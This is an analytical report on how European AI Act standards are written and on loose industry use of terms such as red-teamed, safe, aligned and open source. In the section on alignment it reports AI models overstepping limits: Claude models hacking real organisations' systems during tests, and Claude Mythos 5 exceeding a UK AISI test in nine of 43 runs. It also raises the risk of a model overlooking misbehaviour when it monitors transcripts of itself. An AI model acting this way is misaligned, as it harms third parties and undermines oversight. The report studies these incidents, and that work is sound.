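Two of the four nevertheless hold important posts. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. Corporate Europe Observatory sees a sign of corporate power in the fact that company employees convene many working groups at the international level, because convenors decide when a group has reached consensus. By the same reasoning, the convenor from Small Business Standards is some evidence against the idea that large companies control JTC 21.

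Small companies' participation counts for less as protection for the public. A small company that sells a hiring tool has the same reason as a large one to want requirements that are cheap to meet, and may find the cost harder to bear. But it has a stronger interest in clear wording, because it can't afford lawyers to interpret vague wording.

### One employer, several countries

The insiders complain most about companies that speak through several delegations at once. A company can usually join the standards body of any country where it has an office, for a fee that is small for a multinational. It can then ask each body to let it send someone to JTC 21. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that some companies also pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office.

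One expert with long experience in AI standardisation described seven people from different countries raising their hands together and expressing much the same view. This looked like consensus, but the expert then realised that all seven had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company.

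This would work because participants in JTC 21 meetings hear a speaker's name and country but not the employer. The committee's online platform also shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. Suppose 20 people from 12 countries regularly attend a working group, and seven of them work for one company but represent different countries. They are about a third of the room, but they appear to speak for more than half of the countries, so their opposition looks important enough to block a consensus.

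Roberts and Ziosi heard similar accounts in their 50 interviews, which were mostly about international standards on fairness. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts in several national committees, which helps them at ISO and IEC because each country has one vote. Their study is academic and addressed different questions, so it lends some support to the campaigners' findings, but it doesn't confirm any particular episode in JTC 21.

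Large companies can also gain influence through senior posts and hospitality. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at the company's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position agreed at home, but one expert explained that they can still exert influence through how they present it, for instance by abstaining in a way that prompts others to object.

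None of these accounts identifies a clause that changed because employees of the same company spoke through different delegations. Seven engineers who build the same products may agree without instructions from a manager. The practice is still objectionable, because the others in the room can't tell whether they are hearing seven independent opinions or one company's position. CEN and CENELEC could fix much of this without naming individual experts, by publishing how many experts each company has and how many delegations they sit in.

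### Who has the time

*From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis in law, draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can pay for it. Academics and civil society experts are often frustrated because they struggle to find the time and money.

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who can barely manage five. Another thought it took more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A non-profit expert in JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

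A national AI committee may officially have more than a hundred members, but an anonymous officer on one said that about twenty keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, industry's share of 143 or 200 members matters little. A company with two full-time drafters could have more effect on the text than thirty academics who attend the plenary.

Whoever submits the first draft also has an advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that a working group often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can submit it. The group then discusses changes to that policy, and the closer the final standard stays to it, the less the company has to change. This could happen without bad faith, because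 a group with a deadline and no draft will welcome competent text from anyone.

The companies with this influence are not always the ones that build the most advanced AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced developers were largely absent from standards committees. These developers have no tradition of standards work and prefer bodies that move faster. Accounts of JTC 21 most often mention Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, which have long experience with standards for other technologies. It would therefore be partly wrong to say that the leading model developers have captured the writing of Europe's AI standards.

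Wider participation also has drawbacks. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that newcomers who couldn't attend consistently had slowed the work by reopening questions on which the group had nearly agreed. This suggests that making a committee more balanced can delay its standards. Longer-term funding would help more than extra invitations, because the delays come from people who can attend only now and then.

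Gornet also offers an explanation for weak standards other than lobbying. Under the AI Act, technical specialists have to deal with ethics and fundamental rights, which confuses them, and they are under pressure to deliver on time. To avoid hard choices about values, standards bodies write general texts that repeat the principles in older ethics charters and are too imprecise for anyone to check compliance.

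Lobbying would also produce vague wording. An expert active in both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that because of lobbying many international standards contain only recommendations. Comparing which parts of a text are vague could help distinguish the two explanations. The wording should be loosest on matters such as how much bias is acceptable if experts were avoiding arguments about values, but just as loose on expensive, uncontroversial matters, such as how many test cases to run or how long to keep records, if companies were avoiding costs. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for JTC 21's drafts.

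### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest test of what large companies could get from JTC 21 was a dispute over an existing standard. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. SC 42 had produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to the expert who sat on both committees, US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it.

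Adopting it would have saved the committee a lot of time, and a company that sells in Europe, Japan and Canada would have needed one management system instead of two. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements with their international counterparts that favour existing international standards where these meet European requirements. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of international ones.

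The trouble was that ISO and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO's general vocabulary for risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management standard are normally the organisation's own. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

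Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants over 50 each year. The company that runs it expects to pay €20,000 to settle complaints and saves €200,000 in recruiters' time. The risk looks small and worth taking if "risk" means a threat to the company's objectives. But if it means harm to people, the savings don't reduce it, and the company has to ask how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is. The company could truthfully say it "manages AI risk" under either definition.

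The expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the international definition until it came up in JTC 21. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, also objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it where necessary. The dispute held up work on quality management for more than a year.

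The Commission agreed with the critics and ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the quality management duty. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286.

This is the best evidence that the safeguards can work. Well-resourced companies wanted a particular text, but experts on the committee and officials outside it found the same flaw in a definition and stopped the text from going through. The companies still got part of what they wanted, because the line-by-line approach let the committee keep parts of the international text. They may also have gained from the delay, which contributed to the postponement of the Act's duties. Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at the international level, but they gave no proof, and a dispute over an important definition takes time even when everyone acts in good faith.

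International texts still shape much of the rest. The committee's autumn 2024 progress chart showed that more than a third of its standards in development had a high or very high similarity to international ones. Seven of those international standards had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. European civil society groups with a right to sit in JTC 21 have no automatic right to sit in SC 42, where some of the wording they argue about in Europe was written.

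### What the Commission checks

Commission officials watch the committee closely. Seven are registered as observers, including five from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend plenaries and working groups and explain what the law means, but cannot vote. About a dozen officials reviewed the draft standards in February 2025, using the same checklist as for the final assessment. The Commission decided to do the assessments itself, although it has hired consultants for other laws. One of those consultants was EY, which has people on JTC 21.

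The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't cover the legal requirements, but it says it may not interfere with the technical content of one that does. Its review is therefore well suited to catching a definition of risk that contradicts the Act. It is less useful against a standard that covers every article of the Act with undemanding tests, because the Act often sets no number that officials could compare the tests against.

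Refusing a standard is also difficult for the Commission. It could write its own "common specifications" in place of a deficient standard, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was already worried about delays. An official who finds a standard mediocre therefore has to decide whether accepting it is better than having no standard for another year. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it, and the Commission then decides whether the citation stays.

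### The Ombudsman's inquiry and the legal argument

Corporate Europe Observatory took its objections to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

The complaint rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and pointed to the Commission's duty to closely monitor how they are prepared. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest justified giving people access to such standards, even though standards bodies sell them. The complainant argues that if a standard is law, the people who write it should follow the same rules of openness and accountability as other lawmakers.

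The Commission answers that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argues that drafts, minutes and expert contributions have no legal effect, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover them, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an earlier reply to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) also raised data protection and copyright, and suggested that anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part.

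This answer may well be a correct reading of the judgments, but it gives the public access when it is least useful. By the time the Official Journal cites a standard, the working group has finished bargaining and the national bodies have voted. Telling people to join the committee if they want to read its minutes doesn't help much either, because one expert waited nine months for documents. Anyone can comment on the enquiry draft, but it doesn't show what earlier versions required or who asked for the changes.

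The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, didn't accept that the court had settled the matter. In her letter of April 2026, published as European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the judges had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

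In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

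The Ombudsman's finding deserves weight because her staff inspected documents from the Commission and obtained information from the standards bodies. But it addresses a narrower question than the campaigners' headline claim, because she investigates EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. She found that the Commission had supervised the process properly, but large companies could still have too much influence inside it. Her suggestions aren't binding. The Commission has separately proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe.

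### Fewer votes, faster texts

CEN and CENELEC's national members normally vote twice on a standard. They vote on a draft at the public enquiry, the committee works through the comments, and they then accept or reject the final wording in a formal vote. In October 2025, with the standards for the AI Act already late, the two bodies allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard directly after a positive enquiry vote. They also let small groups of already active experts finish the most delayed drafts.

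Skipping the formal vote saves months, and a draft must still win the first vote. But it means that countries no longer all have to take a position on the final text, and the four organisations without voting rights lose time they could use to persuade national bodies to reject wording they dislike. The small drafting groups carry a greater risk. If only a handful of people ever write the standards, restricting the work to those already active formally excludes everyone else, and large companies can most easily afford to keep someone active.

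The faster procedure did not necessarily produce weaker requirements. A company that benefits from delay would have preferred the slower procedure, and a later standard leaves job applicants unprotected for longer.

EN 18286 was the first of the standards to be cited in the Official Journal, in October 2026. The texts on risk management and on the "trustworthiness framework", which covers matters such as transparency, human oversight and accuracy, will be harder to get right. Gornet describes the framework as the main standard for complying with the Act and warns that it may largely repeat existing legal and ethical requirements. The Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until they can judge it "acceptable". A risk management standard that also leaves "acceptable" to the provider's judgement would add paperwork without clarifying what the Act requires.

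### An outcome or only a procedure?

Critics of AI standards often complain that they tell a company what steps to take and never what result to reach. Hallensleben himself made a milder version of this point, saying that standards tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The quality management duty behind EN 18286 is a good test of this criticism. Among other things, Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have procedures for examining, testing and validating a system before, during and after development, and to set how often it will carry them out.

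In the hiring tool example, the provider's written procedure requires a comparison every three months of how many men and women the tool shortlists. In the spring, it shortlists 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. An employee records the figures, and a manager decides that the gap reflects differences in experience and signs the form. An auditor who checks only this duty will find a procedure, a schedule and a signed record, and will pass the provider whatever the figures are.

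The requirement is procedural because the legislators wrote the duty that way, so it would be unfair to blame the committee. Other articles deal with biased data and accuracy. The record is still useful, since a regulator who later suspects discrimination would otherwise have nothing to examine. But a buyer who reads in an advertisement or contract that a tool "conforms to EN 18286" may wrongly think that somebody has approved its results.

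Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence and resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet this criterion, because it is about how a company works. Hallensleben's objection that ISO/IEC 42001 was about organisations therefore applies to some degree to any standard of this type, including the one that replaced it. The replacement could still correct the purpose of the procedures by aiming them at preventing harm to people instead of harm to the company.

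An outcome requirement for the same tool might use the "four-fifths" rule from US employment practice, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as possible evidence of discrimination. The women's rate here is 60% of the men's, so the tool would fail, and any outsider with the figures could confirm it. But one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a standard built on this rule would be illegal under UK equality law. A provider could also pass by adding ten women to the shortlist at random, which would raise the ratio to exactly 80% without helping the women who deserved a place.

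Committees therefore have good reasons for avoiding numbers, and companies welcome this. One international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, handles the difficulty by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't directly address fairness. That makes bias easier to measure, but a tool can very accurately predict past hiring decisions that were unfair.

Gornet argues that AI standards should not try to set thresholds for fundamental rights, and proposes writing them for particular uses instead of for all AI. A standard for hiring tools could name the groups to compare, the minimum number of applications to test and the errors to report, without fixing how large a gap between groups the law permits. Two auditors who followed it would at least produce the same figures. This approach looks more promising than either a universal threshold or a general duty to have a procedure. It would also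 require many more working groups, and the large companies that already have full-time staff on the existing ones are best able to staff them.

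## How developers use the words in practice

A provider that claims conformity with EN 18286 can at least point to a published standard. Most of the words in developers' own announcements have no such standard, and they are used loosely for different reasons. "Red-teamed" has several published definitions, all so broad that almost any testing qualifies. "Aligned" has no common definition, so each developer measures its models against its own idea of good behaviour. "Open source" has a workable definition that many developers ignore. "Safe" has an old definition in engineering standards, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

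Industry influence over a committee could explain why a definition of red-teaming is loose, but not why a company calls a model open source when the model doesn't meet a definition that the company failed to block.

### Four definitions of red-teaming

NIST's security glossary defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used the term more broadly. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order used "red-teaming" for any organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently in a controlled setting and with the developers' help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out that such testing need not concern security or use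 adversarial methods.

The Frontier Model Forum, the association of large developers, published its own definition of red teaming on 24 October, six days before the order, according to its *Publications* list. Its *What is red teaming?* describes a structured process for probing AI systems for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The Forum admitted that the term lacked a clear definition.

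SC 42, the international AI committee, and the ISO/IEC committee for software engineering are working on a definition that will appear in part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI. ISO/IEC describes the planned text as "technology-agnostic guidance" on terminology, ways of attacking a system, and how to plan and carry out the tests. The project began in April 2025, and DIN still listed the text as a work item in August 2026.

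| Text | Written by | Who tests | How long | With what access | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST security glossary | US government security specialists | An authorised group acting as the attacker | No minimum | Not fixed | Nothing |
| Executive order, 2023 | US presidency | Usually a dedicated team | No minimum | Not fixed | Nothing, though makers of the most powerful models had to report results to the government |
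| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Large developers | Anyone | No minimum | Not fixed | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Experts from national standards bodies | In draft | In draft | In draft | In draft |

Suppose two employees of a company that sells a hiring tool spend an afternoon feeding it CVs from a prepared list and looking for odd rankings. This is a structured search for flaws, so the tool counts as red-teamed under both the order's definition and the Forum's. If the employees also pretend to be applicants trying to trick the tool, they probably meet NIST's definition too. Most buyers would expect "red-teamed" to exclude a test like this, so by that measure all three definitions are too broad.

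President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was a government text, yet it defined red-teaming no more strictly than the developers did themselves, so it doesn't follow that industry weakened the terms. The order's advantage was that it required developers to report their results to the government, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The comparison is imperfect because seven large companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would red-team their models, so officials knew how the industry used the term.

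The broader meaning is also useful, because a hiring tool can discriminate without anybody attacking it, and a team that only imitates attackers might never look for that. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI mostly uses this meaning. It distinguishes teams of experts from teams drawn from the public and notes that results depend on the testers' expertise, but it sets no minimum standard for either kind of team.

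Drafters could be more specific if they wanted to be. The EU's code of practice, for example, has rules on evaluators' independence, time and access. The planned ISO/IEC text may be as detailed, but its stated scope is guidance, so it would not set requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### One word for very different tests

The Forum's paper includes case studies from four members, all based on work from 2022 and 2023. Each developer calls its work red-teaming.

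| Developer and model | Testers | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 20 of its own experts, later more than 50, plus a few national security specialists | Weekly rounds, no total given | First the raw GPT-4 model, then the product with its safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside researchers and professionals | No figure given | Early versions, and versions with safeguards still in development |
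| Google DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model, with software scoring the replies | No figure given | A chatbot version of the model |
| Anthropic, an unnamed model | Outside biosecurity experts | More than 150 hours over six months | A special interface without the public product's monitoring |

The biosecurity experts' 150 hours come to about four working weeks for one person. Anthropic taught them how to get around the model's safeguards, so they didn't have to spend those hours working it out themselves. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, software did most of the testing. One model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a scoring program picked out the harmful answers.

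A buyer who sees only "red-teamed" can't tell which of these happened. The methods also suit different problems. Automated questioning works well for measuring how often a model produces offensive replies, but it takes an expert to recognise that an answer about a pathogen is dangerously correct. A minimum number of hours that made sense for the biosecurity experts would be pointless for a program that can ask thousands of questions overnight. This is a decent reason for a standard to avoid a single threshold, but it doesn't justify letting developers omit who tested the model, for how long and with what access, since any of the four could have stated that in a paragraph.

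The Frontier Model Forum reports that Google DeepMind's method generated about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies, but the abstract of the original 2022 paper mentions "tens of thousands" of offensive replies. The Forum seems to have counted every question as one that drew an offensive reply. This mistake makes the model look far worse, and the testing far more productive, than they were.

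A developer could also find serious problems in a model, fix none of them and still truthfully describe it as red-teamed. OpenAI acknowledged in its case study that it had reduced many of the risks its testers found but that some remained.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers more companies than the earlier evidence, scoring 13 developers on how much they disclose. It found that developers generally tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for an outsider to understand or repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. If 200 of 1,000 safety questions appeared in a model's training data, its score partly reflects memory, and readers can't correct for that without knowing the overlap.

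### "Safe" and the benchmark makers

ISO and IEC's guide for standards writers defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. This works fairly well for ladders, because decades of accident data and product rules have settled which risks people will tolerate. Nobody has settled this for a chatbot that millions of people use for everything from recipes to medical advice, so whoever applies the definition decides which risks are tolerable.

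Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, which covers generative systems that take text and produce text, should eventually offer more. ISO/IEC treats safety there as one part of quality, which testers assess by methods that include red-teaming. Part 8 builds on part 7, so the international standard for judging whether a chatbot is safe will rely on a description of red-teaming that the committee hasn't finished.

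Benchmarks have partly filled the gap. MLCommons reports that two other parts of the series now refer to its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. One is part 2, an overview of AI testing that ISO/IEC (2025) released in November 2025. These references do not require anyone to use the benchmarks, but they make the scores look more official.

MLCommons introduced its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It sends a model thousands of provocative requests, in categories such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the answers that break its rules. MLCommons keeps some of the requests secret, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. The grades are relative. At launch, a model earned "good" if it gave between half and one and a half times as many rule-breaking answers as a reference system built from small open-weight models. If the reference broke the rules in 4%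 of its answers, a model that did so in 6% would still earn "good". The grade is useful for comparing products, but it doesn't establish that 6% is tolerable.

MLCommons is largely an industry body. Its members fund it, and its founding board in 2020 had people from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia alongside one Harvard professor. It now helps to write part 8, which it expects to address what makes a benchmark good. MLCommons has an obvious interest in the answer because it has its own benchmarks. It also has more practical experience of the question than almost anyone else in SC 42, and it offers small companies an attractive alternative to paying for a proprietary test. Its appeal for volunteers included the remark that "standards are made by those in the room", so it is open about the advantage of taking part.

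According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary of the transparency index, xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about the risks of their models or what they do to reduce them. If either company called a model safe, buyers would have no disclosures to check the claim against.

### "Aligned" by whose measure?

An aligned model is, roughly, one that tries to do what people want. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines robustness and controllability but has no entry for alignment. The leading developers don't appear to rely on any other standards body's definition.

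Developers write their own standards for how models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Since October 2026 the document has been based on five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and harm minimisation and honesty among the others. OpenAI chooses the values and decides how much each one counts. If OpenAI reported that a model followed the Model Spec 98% of the time, and a competitor reported 95% against its own document, the figures would not show that OpenAI's model was better aligned.

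A company's own measures can still produce results it does not welcome. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) classes the behaviour as misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment. A developer with a narrower measure, such as whether the models followed instructions, might have found much less to criticise, since they had been instructed to break in.

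Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, names two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both in the documents it released with earlier models, so customers who read those documents knew that Claude was aligned only to a degree. Anthropic had never really denied what TechSpot reported in its headline, *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), but the news would have been more surprising to customers who knew only the word "aligned".

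Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much depends on the developer. Its first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

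Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts, so using a model to review them was reasonable. But if Claude tends to explain away a certain kind of bad behaviour when it acts, it may also do so when it reviews transcripts. Notably, the fourth incident was discovered because an outsider was about to look.

The UK's AI Security Institute, another outsider, found a separate case. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left it connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute published its report on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic's assessment.

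In all these tests the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general releases, so the results don't show how often the public product would do the same. They do show why "safe" and "aligned" need separate definitions. Safeguards may stop a model from doing harm it would otherwise do, and a buyer may then consider it safe, but blocking an action doesn't make the model better aligned.

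### Models sold as open

Of these terms, only "open source" has both a detailed definition and outside auditors who check products against similar criteria. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index. Its *Main database of generative AI systems* is meant to include any generative system that can follow instructions and that its maker calls "open" or "open source". The researchers grade each system as open, partial or closed on 14 criteria. Five concern what the developer has released, such as training data, weights and code, six concern documentation, and three concern access and licensing.

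In late August 2026 the European Open Source AI Index listed 123 systems, roughly from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, came first, followed by Apertus, a Swiss public project. OLMo, from the non-profit Ai2, was fourth. Meta's Llama 4 was 86th, Mistral Large 3 was 96th and xAI's Grok 2 was second from last. Many systems have similar grades, so a difference of a few places means little.

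The entries for popular models show a common pattern, in which the developer gives away the weights and keeps the rest:

- Mistral Large 3 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information about its training data.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has downloadable weights and a public code repository, but according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) entry the repository contains no code.

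Size and commercial ownership don't fully explain what each developer withholds. Meta also makes a speech recognition system that ranks 16th and a small language model that ranks 17th, so the company can release models more openly but chooses not to with its best-known ones.

Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, ranks last. Dingemanse (2025), who helps run the index, found that Proton advertised Lumo as "fully open source" although it met none of the criteria. Proton replied that Lumo wasn't a model and that it used open models, including OLMo. Lumo's phone and web apps are open source. Dingemanse answered that Proton hadn't published Lumo's instructions or how it picks a model for each question, so users never know which model they are getting. Proton had a fair point that a service built from several models fits awkwardly in a list of models. But Proton also advertised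 that anyone could verify from the code that Lumo was private and secure, and nobody can use the apps' code to verify what happens on Proton's servers.

The ranking doesn't measure how many developers break the Open Source AI Definition. It includes systems whose makers claimed only to be "open", a word no definition covers. It also gives credit for a peer-reviewed paper, which the definition doesn't require, and only two of its 14 criteria concern training data. OpenAI's Whisper ranks 20th although OpenAI has never released its training recordings. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) adds that the index treats any one of four disclosures as satisfactory: a list of sources, the exact mixture of data, the filtering method or the full dataset. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs the list of sources, and a good grade doesn't guarantee that the developer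 has published one.

The index also conflicts with one of the Open Source Initiative's results. Four of the five systems that passed the Initiative's 2024 review rank in the index's top 21, but the fifth belongs to the Crystal family, which ranks 111th. Crystal's makers assessed their own work for the Initiative and may have been generous. The index entry could equally be incomplete, since volunteers help maintain it.

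Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) comes closer to applying the definition itself. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Initiative asks for. The Initiative's AI and software definitions are easy to confuse, and Mozilla does so in its own summary. The ten points it prints as "the OSI definition" come from the older software definition, which has no rule about training data. The finding about the 16 releases still stands because the AI definition does have such a rule.

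Some developers acknowledge that they use the word differently. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reports that Meta objected to the Initiative's yes-or-no test in 2024. Meta preferred a spectrum on which developers choose how much to release, and argued that few models met the definition and none of those was among the best. The argument for a spectrum is reasonable, because a model with free weights is much more useful to a small company than one it can only rent. But Meta could have used the phrase "open weights", which already describes that position on the spectrum.

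Public criticism has had some effect. Dingemanse reports that model providers such as Mistral have retreated from "open source" to "open weights". The retreat was incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page on which Mistral refers to its "Open-Source models" and, in the same passage, says it keeps their training data and training logic proprietary. The G7 digital ministers also approved a text on "shared language" for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the Open Source Initiative, according to a post in the discussion *Open source in the AI age* (2026).

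### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers closed models as well as open ones. Researchers from Stanford and other universities check whether a developer makes public 100 kinds of information, from the sources of its training data to how people use the finished model, and award one point for each. They ask companies to submit a report, and since 2025 they have compiled one themselves for some companies that decline.

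| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The two editions are hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, while four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged only 21.5.

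Of those nine companies, only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores. The other seven fell from an average of 54 to 39, with Meta losing 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Stricter indicators probably account for some of this, though IBM faced the same indicators and scored 95. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

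Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other companies, which may explain their scores, because business customers have more reason than ordinary users to ask how a model was built and more power to insist on an answer.

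A high score shows only that a developer disclosed information. A developer that published a thorough account of a weak safety test would still earn the points. The two indexes can also rate the same company differently. IBM's Granite is only 71st of 123 on the European list, partly because the Stanford index gives points for information about matters such as computing power and a model's effects on society, which the European index doesn't grade. The indexes also assess different model versions. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the models behind the latest scores include Claude 4, o3 and Llama 4. These models are now well behind the best.

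Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, because they can add information they had never published before. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral was one of those that stopped, so its 37-point fall reflects a mix of greater secrecy, stricter indicators and the lack of a company-written report.

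## What weak definitions do to markets and oversight

A loosely defined term can relieve a company of a legal duty, help it win customers, or delay a law while a committee argues over the definition. The first effect is the easiest to establish because the rules are public. Evidence that certificates bring in business comes mostly from older industries. Late standards helped postpone the EU's rules on high-risk AI, but it's much less certain that any company caused the delay on purpose.

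### What "open source" is worth under the AI Act

The AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties. Legislators thought such models help research, and that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model is already transparent.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain who qualifies. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. It may require credit for the developer and rule out uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or makes companies seek further permission once they exceed a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does above 700 million a month. Developers also can't charge for the model indirectly, for example by offering it only on their own paid website, though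 they may sell optional support.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
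| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

The Commission's test is strict about licences, but it doesn't require developers to publish the training code or the detailed data information in the Open Source AI Definition. The technical documentation in the first row covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which published weights don't reveal. The law therefore waives a transparency duty for developers who may have kept that information secret. Developers must still provide the copyright policy and the data summary because, as the Commission acknowledges, an open licence may reveal little about the training data.

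This definition seems to let in products that its purpose would exclude, but legislators wrote it, and the text alone doesn't show that industry asked for it. The Commission's interpretation also went against Meta, the best-known company to call restricted models open source. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could read the exemption more broadly.

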